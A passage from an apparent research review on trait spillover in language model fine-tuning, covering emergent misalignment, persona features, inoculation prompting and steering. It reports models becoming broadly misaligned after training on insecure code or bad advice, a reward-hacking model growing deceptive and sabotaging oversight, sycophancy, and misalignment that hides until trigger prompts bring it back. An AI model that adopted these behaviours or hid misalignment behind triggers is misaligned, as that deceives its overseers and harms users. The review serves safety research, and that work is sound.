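Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o. They told the model in a system prompt that it held one of the ten values, which they defined. They showed it answers to real users' questions and asked it to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar each answer was to its own thoughts. People had earlier rated the same answers and filled in a values questionnaire, so the researchers knew which answers appeal to people who hold each value.

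The results mostly follow the circle. Seventeen of the 20 effects between immediate neighbours were increases, and 16 of the 20 between the opposing groups were decreases. For example, prompting for power raised achievement by 0.49 points and lowered universalism by 1.10.

There were exceptions. Prompting for security raised security by 0.56 points but raised self-direction, which should oppose it, by 0.84. Prompting for tradition lowered benevolence, a neighbouring value, by 0.75. Prompting for benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. Han, Choi and colleagues interpret this last result as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

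Drift is a simpler explanation for much of the benevolence result. The study also gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles, such as being Hindu or over 80. Every profile lowered benevolence and raised security, including opposites such as "male" and "female". GPT-4o scores high on benevolence by default, so almost any profile may move it away from that default. Even a small rise in benevolence therefore suggests that the benevolence prompt worked.

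The scoring may also have helped produce the circle. Each value's score is relative to the model's average rating of all the answers, so some values tend to fall when others rise. This relative scoring can't explain why the opposing values in particular fell. But some answers were linked to more than one value, and if neighbouring values share answers, their scores will tend to rise together whatever the model has learned about them.

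### The circle inside a model

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each value, they computed one steering vector from answers that expressed the value without any instruction and another from answers the model gave when prompted to hold it. They then found the direction the two vectors shared.

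A two-dimensional map of the ten common directions kept 72.5% of their variation and resembled Schwartz's circle. After the researchers rotated and scaled the map to fit, it matched the expected positions of the four broad groups of values with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences between prompted and unprompted vectors didn't form a circle and were similar for all ten values. Adding their average to the activations made models much more likely to follow harmful instructions. Prompting a model for any value therefore seems to make it somewhat more obedient in general, which is a kind of drift specific to prompting.

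The vectors also had effects beyond questionnaire answers. On a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations, steering towards power increased both, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

Vectors computed from English conversations also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, which suggests that they capture meaning and not just English phrasing. On the questionnaire, the unprompted vectors raised the target value by an average of 1.86 points in English and by 1.29 to 2.13 in the other languages. But links learned from text can also carry over between languages. For example, a model that has learned from English novels that ambitious people neglect their friends may well apply the idea in Korean.

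Two values might also have similar vectors because the vectors were computed from many of the same answers. GPT-4o-mini decided which answers expressed each value, and an answer about volunteering at a shelter could easily count for both universalism and benevolence. Computing each vector only from answers that express that value and none of its neighbours would test this. If the vectors still formed a circle, the model must relate the values in some way that doesn't depend on their appearing in the same answer.

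## Whether spillover follows patterns in the training data

A model might link two traits only because they often occur in the same texts. In an example that Marks and colleagues take from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), a language model trained to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. This is an extreme case, because neither trait implies the other and neither is part of anyone's personality. Nineteenth-century books contain both the names and the number, so text is the most obvious source of the link.

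### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the character who is speaking, offers an explanation for this link. Someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and so would say that the United States has fewer states than it has today.

The strictest version treats fine-tuning as an update of probabilities:

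P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | prompt, character)

In this invented example, a user asks for some code, and the training answer contains a security flaw that the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 45% | 1% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
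| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 41% | 89% |

If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, all three characters would probably write it, so the probabilities would hardly change. The reason for a request should therefore affect spillover even when the answer is the same.

Marks and colleagues also cite behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have taught. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of such answers.

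They think the strict version is probably too strong. In one of their tests, a user's message begins by saying that a coin flip will decide whether the model solves a dice problem or helps poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote the coin result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each result about half the time. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the assistant's.

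Models also make mistakes that no human character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limited skill at playing its character. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that doesn't fit their account. They are unsure how complete the account is, and think that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

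### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case the account tries to explain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version still taught the model to write insecure code, so learning to do that was not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour.

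*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reproduced the effect in four open-weight models. Each learned from 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one field, then answered eight open-ended questions thirty times each. These are the percentages of answers that an LLM judge rated as misaligned but still coherent:

| Model | Medical training | Legal training | Security training |
|---|---|---|---|
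| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

Copies trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240, so drift from fine-tuning can't explain the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model was trained on bad advice about cars and then asked for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

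Losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests can't be the whole cause of the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that this fine-tuning made a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse such requests about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The fine-tuning may still have eroded other parts of the model's post-training.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and the model again became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes identified itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

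The effect is easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A model that had switched characters might well switch back this easily. Spillover also depends on the fault. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

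If training examples are evidence about a character, training on openly evil answers should change a model's behavior more broadly than training on wrong ones. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The evil answers caused much more misalignment and left scores on a knowledge test almost unchanged, while the wrong answers lowered those scores. But this only weakly supports the persona account, because evil answers directly teach much of what the misalignment test measures. The wrong answers caused almost no misalignment, even though they came from the dataset that Wang and colleagues had used to misalign GPT-4o. The effect of such answers evidently depends on the model or the details of training.

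### Features for villains and for sarcasm

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, each active on a certain kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad answers, then steered the model along each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

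The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or a villain in fan fiction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the tests showed no misalignment.

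Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one for long satirical passages of terrible advice. This is some of the best evidence that spillover follows patterns in text. Absurdly bad advice is often a joke in writing, even though most people who give bad advice in real life are mistaken. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong answers, models trained on obviously wrong ones gave more satirical or absurd answers, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. *Side Effects of Character Training* found that models trained on bad medical advice became more sarcastic, which the same pattern could explain.

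The features don't suggest a single evil character. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering towards a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

The method is also biased towards explanations based on pretraining. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text will mostly find features that are useful for that text, and could miss new ones that fine-tuning creates. Marks and colleagues make the related point that features reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret.

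### Tracing the features to kinds of documents

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* tried to find out what sort of text these features come from. The researchers took a million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly each page activated 23 features that can cause misalignment. Three kinds of document kept appearing near the top:

- stories and fan pages about manipulative villains
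- accounts of domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse
- ironic or mocking writing on almost any subject

This result is partly circular. The researchers relied partly on feature descriptions to choose which features to test, favouring those that mentioned manipulation, jailbreaks or mockery. These descriptions are usually based on the text that activates a feature most, so it isn't surprising that the top documents matched.

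The paper describes the attribution as correlational. A document that strongly activates a feature may have had no part in creating it. The four models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the million pages come from a similar public collection, and the models may not have learned from them.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on the documents. Models trained on human-written pages, lightly edited into answers, gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini worked from random pages instead, the misalignment rate was 4.0%.

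The content of the documents therefore matters, but so does either the format of the synthetic answers or the style of the model that wrote them. The paper raises the possibility that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. If so, training on an answer to a user's question would do this more effectively than training on a web page about a villain.

### Further training on different corpora

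A more direct approach is to train copies of one model on different texts and compare their personalities. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of text, such as court opinions, classic literature, or programming forums with code. Each copy was trained on about 69 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then answered a thousand-question Big Five questionnaire. They conclude that the language of a corpus causes particular traits, for example that frequent commands make a model more extraverted.

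The scores don't support this. All of them, including the original model's, were between 2.75 and 3.46 on a five-point scale. Random answers would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the models' standard deviations were between 1.07 and 1.58, so many of the answers may have been close to random. If the questions were divided about evenly among the five traits, noise alone would spread eleven scores over about 0.3 points. The scores for extraversion and agreeableness varied no more than that, but those for openness and conscientiousness varied by about 0.5, so the corpora may have had some effect on these two traits.

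Training on each of the eleven corpora lowered extraversion, which looks more like drift than an effect of what the texts contained. Across the eleven copies, the share of commands in the corpus correlates with extraversion at about −0.3, which is in the opposite direction to the proposed link and weak enough to be chance. Even a clear result would have applied only to what the models say about themselves, which is a poor guide to how they behave.

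### Shared wording or a shared source

If spillover came only from wording, it should be largest where the test resembles the training text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, ways of coping and explanations of events.

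One study trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from the viewpoint of one of six beliefs. The models then completed a questionnaire written by clinicians, choosing among six replies to each situation. On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral reactions did not produce this increase.

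The effect remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text. When they described the belief in the prompt instead of training the models on it, the same control removed the effect almost entirely. Similarity to the text therefore can't fully explain the effect of training, but the prompt may only have led the models to choose replies that resembled the description.

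Training models on the belief that they are incapable also changed their behaviour. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, these models replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

The results only partly fit the persona account. If training updates the model's picture of the assistant, another person's thoughts should have much less effect than the assistant's own words. In Llama-3.1-8B, presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam reduced the effect by only a quarter, from 22.0 points to 16.5. The models' judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, shifted by a similar amount. The models seem to have learned something about people in general as well as about the assistant.

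A model could learn this whole pattern from text, because people who feel incapable write about buses, work and friends in ways that reflect it. These results therefore don't show that the models have human-like minds. But the pattern the model learned must be more abstract than shared words or topics.

### Installing and weakening a link

Researchers can also create a link themselves. One experiment made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct express a love of owls whenever it became misaligned:

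1. The researcher trained an adapter on bad financial advice, which made the model broadly misaligned, and then froze the adapter.
2. With the adapter attached, the researcher trained the underlying model to answer neutral questions as an owl lover would. In alternate batches, with the adapter detached, the model learned to answer normally.
3. The researcher removed the adapter, which left a model that behaved normally.
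4. A new adapter, trained from scratch on the same financial advice, brought the owls back. When asked for its favourite animal, the model chose the owl 91.7% of the time on average.

New adapters trained on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment produced owl rates of 64.2% and 74.2%, so the link was at least partly with misalignment in general, not just with financial advice.

A similar method can weaken an existing link. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the underlying model to keep answering questions on other subjects as the original model would, with and without the adapter. These are the percentages of misaligned answers after later fine-tuning on each kind of bad advice:

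| Fine-tuning data | In the same field, before | In the same field, after | In other fields, before | In other fields, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56 | 46 | 26 | 11 |
| Financial | 90.3 | 91.9 | 50.9 | 26 |
| Sports | 89.5 | 90.8 | 21.5 | 8.9 |

The model still learned the bad behaviour just as well for financial and sports advice, but the behaviour spread to other fields about half as much for financial advice and two-fifths as much for sports advice.

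These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that meaning alone determines spillover. Bad financial advice meant the same thing before and after the five rounds, yet its side effects fell by about half, and misalignment doesn't imply a fondness for owls. The experiments show only that training can create a link between traits and that later training can weaken one. They don't show that the links in ordinary models came from text, because the researcher tied the owls directly to an internal state of the model. The weakening experiment used one small model and didn't check whether other traits changed.

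### Different documents before the same fine-tuning

A more direct way to test the role of text would be to train copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tune them all in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues that varied how often the pretraining data described AI systems behaving badly or well. The finished assistant behaved worse with more descriptions of bad behaviour and better with more descriptions of good behaviour. This shows that documents can shape a model's character, but not that they can link one trait to another.

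Model spec midtraining applies the same idea between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Copies of a model first train on documents about different specs and then receive the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference in how they generalise must come from the documents.

Researchers could test whether spillover follows patterns in the training data by training two copies of a model on different documents about invented characters. The cautious characters would be generous in one copy's documents and mean in the other's. Both copies would then learn caution from the same examples, none of which involves generosity. If generosity rose in one copy and fell in the other, the documents must have caused the difference, because the meaning of caution and its place in human personality would be the same for both.

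Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used a related two-stage design to study how far a behaviour spreads from one system prompt to others. They trained a model to be sycophantic under a prompt that gave it a playful character. Sycophancy was 26 points more common under that prompt than under others. With another copy of the model, they first trained the playful character to respond to ordinary web text as the model does by default, then applied the same sycophancy training. The gap was only 5.6 points, so sycophancy had spread much further to the other prompts.

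Making the playful character respond like a different character, such as an angel or an amnesiac, reduced the gap to between 11 and 14 points. Any earlier training may therefore produce part of the effect. But the result shows that the same fine-tuning can change other traits differently depending on what the model learned before.

### Why the method of elicitation matters

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model points in the right direction, though it doesn't explain the differences they found between elicitation methods. Defenders of the model reply that each method gives different evidence about the character. That reply needs a prediction that researchers can check in advance, and Zhao and colleagues offer one based on their proposal that a single default character influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. If so, training that changes the default character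 should have effects across many prompts, while the effects of training under a prompt for a very different character should be limited to that prompt.

To test this, they fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts. Before each run, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further the prompt moved them, the less the behaviour later spread to other prompts (r = 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

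This could explain why a system prompt has different side effects from fine-tuning. The prompt would add a character on top of the default one without replacing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. When they told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%. The owl researcher found something similar in an earlier experiment that linked owls to writing in capital letters. Examples, steering and a new adapter all brought out the owls strongly, but a system prompt asking for capitals did not.

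The difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO is harder to explain this way, because both change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues found that models without safety training became more misaligned than ordinary models under reinforcement learning, but not under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already gives sometimes, so the characters it can strengthen may depend more on the model's initial behavior. If so, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers should have side effects closer to those of GRPO.

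Other findings seem to lie outside the persona account. The harmless science answers that Tang and Yen used passed on a willingness to risk harm, although their content gave little evidence about the writer's character. Spillover also depends on which layers of the network are trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) restricted fine-tuning on an unsafe character to three consecutive layers or blocks at a time. When these were earlier in the network, unsafe behaviour outside the training setting rose more for each increase within it. The choice of layers gives a model no evidence about who is speaking, so the persona account would need a theory of where the network represents characters to predict this result.

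## Forecasting and reducing unwanted spillover

Developers cannot use human psychology or the persona account to reliably predict which other traits a training run will change. They can still make rough forecasts, or change the training so that an unwanted trait is less likely to spread.

### Forecasts by language models

Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the SFT matrix under ten sets of instructions, one of which produced the forecast from human psychology. Claude could read the definitions, test questions and scoring rubrics for all 24 traits, but not the results. Eight of the sets gave it a theory to assume. One theory was that training teaches only a surface style, such as warmth or hedging. Others attributed spillover to overlapping directions in the activations or to a change of persona. The remaining two sets gave no theory and left Claude to use any method or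 to follow its intuition.

The forecasts' rank correlations with the measured spillover ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. The two sets of forecasts made without a theory were among the best three, at 0.34 to 0.35. Repeating one of these two sets with identical instructions gave correlations from 0.29 to 0.35, so small differences between theories mean little.

The theories may have made little difference because Claude still had to decide which traits share a style, a persona or a direction, and each time it probably drew on the same general sense of which traits go together. The third of the top three sets assumed subliminal transmission, in which a model picks up traits from the model that wrote its training data because their weights are similar. That theory predicts broad effects and gives little guidance about any particular pair of traits, so Claude must have supplied most of the detail itself.

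The three models also forecast, for each pair of traits, whether training them on one would raise, lower or not change the other. Hunter and colleagues asked in three ways: directly, after a reflection on the persona account, and with five training examples in place of each trait's name and definition. The averaged answers correlated with the measured spillover at 0.24 and got the direction right in 60% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude. Someone who knew only which traits usually rise after fine-tuning would probably also get the direction right more than half the time. To test whether the models have any special insight into themselves, researchers could ask each one to forecast the others' changes too.

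Forecasts based on measurements do better, though some cost much more:

| Forecast of SFT spillover | Correlation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the other two models | 0.71 | Training other models on the same traits |
| System prompt | 0.58 | One prompt per trait, no training |
| Drift | 0.58 | Earlier training runs on the same model |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best result | 0.35 | Trait definitions and test questions |
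| Neutral training | 0.34 | A few runs on neutral data |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 | Questions to the model |
| Symmetry | 0.18 | Runs that target the measured traits |

A system prompt gives the best forecast of spillover for the compute it takes. Before a training run, a developer could prompt the model to show the trait, test all its other traits, and compare the result with the average shifts from any earlier runs. Projecting the training answers onto persona vectors is another check that takes little compute. If the results look worrying, the developer could try the same data on a smaller model first. Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast separately, so nobody knows how much better a combination would do.

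Forecasts based on system prompts did not predict the rise in harmful compliance that fine-tuning can cause, so a reassuring forecast does not justify skipping tests. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning.

### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning data often show an unwanted trait along with the one a developer wants. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. Two teams developed the method independently in 2025.

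In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an extra instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. In SFT, the push to make a word more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the instruction raises the probability that a model starts its answer in Spanish from 0.001 to 0.9. Then 1 − p falls from 0.999 to 0.1, so the push is about a tenth as strong. On the persona account, similarly, an answer in Spanish reveals little about a speaker who was asked for Spanish.

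The method also works on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

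Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced all four unwanted behaviours. Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the explanation less well, because none of the instructions made the base model Qwen-2-7B cheat on coding tasks before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned.

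The wording of an inoculation prompt can greatly change its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not sycophancy, so inoculating against one trait may not reduce a closely related one.

Inoculation can have side effects. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the tendency to write in capital letters, which the model was supposed to learn, although this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B base, also became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. Neither team measured a broad set of traits before and after inoculation, though both checked some general abilities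 or safety measures.

### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

An inoculated model may keep the unwanted trait and show it only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models behaved well on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when they were given the inoculation prompt or harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

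The problem was smaller when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or on answers that included written reasoning, but neither change removed it. Anthropic's use of inoculation in reinforcement learning probably involves both. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), that work reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%.

Other remedies can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as a Python string. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples also misbehaved when prompts resembled coding tasks. These results cast some doubt on the earlier finding that 120 examples of secure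 code nearly eliminate emergent misalignment, because tests with ordinary questions could miss what remains. Secure code may still be a better remedy than chat, since it corrects the model on coding tasks, where it learned the fault.

Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring back a behaviour that inoculation prompting suppressed. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity was a better predictor than the prompts' wording alone.

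Developers can also inoculate only part of the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared this selective inoculation with ordinary inoculation in six setups, using six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Models trained with selective inoculation showed less of the trait in all 36 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were statistically significant.

### Inoculation with a new word

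Ordinary words have associations that other prompts can trigger by accident. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a token that the model had never seen and teaching it a meaning:

1. They trained the base version of Nemotron-3-Super-120B on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave well outside it.
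2. They trained the model to hold ordinary conversations.
3. They fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt placing it in the special mode.
4. They tested it without the token.

The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall, with less harmful advice and a similar rate of broader misalignment. The new method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and more documents didn't always help.

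The new word didn't prevent accidental triggers either. These are the misalignment rates when the system prompt described an assistant in an ordinary-sounding mode, without using the invented token:

| Mode in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The invented token contained the word "quarantine", which may help explain why that prompt had the largest effect, but the other two modes share only a general idea with it.

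O'Brien and colleagues also gave the model a multiple-choice personality test, making theirs one of the few inoculation studies to measure a wider range of traits. The model scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) without the token, but near the top of the scale on all three when the token was in the prompt. The token also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness, raised extraversion and neuroticism, and had little effect on openness. The invented token thus changed most of the traits measured, although the fine-tuning data contained only bad advice.

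The documents may have created part of this personality, because they describe AI systems in the special mode as cruel and manipulative. Testing the model's personality after it trains on the documents but before the harmful fine-tuning would separate the two influences. The published results also compare the model only with and without the token, so they can't show whether inoculation left its everyday personality as it was before training.

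### Inoculation adapters and concept ablation

Some unwanted traits are hard to elicit with a prompt. For example, a safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech even with an inoculation prompt meant to elicit it. Riché and colleagues instead train an adapter on only the unwanted trait, then attach and freeze it while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less toward it. They then keep only the second adapter.

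Across nine setups, the basic version of this method suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did but retained less of the wanted one, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers found no new accidental triggers in the three setups where they looked for them. Replacing the first adapter with a random one of the same size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so part of the benefit may come from removing any trained adapter.

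Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach. Instead of supplying the unwanted concept during training, it removes the concept from the model's activations. For a concept with a single direction v, scaled to length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2, and subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Training also applies this removal when computing weight updates, so the model has to learn the task without using that direction. In practice, a concept may span several directions, and the method removes them all.

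Riché and colleagues found that concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off than inoculation prompting or their own adapters. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, though, in the three setups where a prompt couldn't reliably bring out the unwanted trait.

Ablation could easily affect other traits. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, so removing the calm direction would shorten the dependable vector to 66% of its length. A model trained this way might learn less dependability from its data, or learn it differently. Riché and colleagues' comparison couldn't detect such an effect, because it scored only one wanted trait, one unwanted trait and the coherence of the answers in each setup. A related method, which steers towards hallucination during training, affected refusals more than hallucination, so the concern is realistic.

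### Setting several traits at once

A developer who wants a particular combination of traits can also steer the finished model instead of training it further. But each steering vector changes the activations that later vectors act on, so a vector fitted on an unsteered model may point in the wrong direction once another vector is active.

Hoppe and colleagues' Sequential Adaptive Steering fits one steering vector per trait, in order. Each vector is the weights of a simple classifier trained to separate activations on text that shows a high level of the trait from activations on text that shows a low level. The first classifier is trained on ordinary activations. Each later one is trained on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths, so its vector has to separate high from low in both cases.

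The method chooses the layer for each trait by how well it separates the two kinds of text:

separation = (μ_high − μ_low)² / (σ²_high + σ²_low)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations along the trait's direction. Hoppe and colleagues also reject any steering strength that makes the text more than 50% less predictable to a language model or lowers scores on standard benchmarks by more than 25%.

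They steered Llama-3-8B towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism while trying to keep openness and conscientiousness neutral. This combination is difficult because steering towards neuroticism alone lowered extraversion in Bhandari and colleagues' tests. The model came close to the intended profile, whereas separately fitted vectors made its text incoherent before the traits had moved much.

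Unlike most tests of inoculation and ablation, this one scored traits the researchers wanted to leave unchanged. But GPT-4 assigned the five scores by judging answers of at most 20 tokens to questionnaire statements. The scores don't show whether the steered model would also become more sycophantic, more power-seeking or more willing to help with harmful requests.
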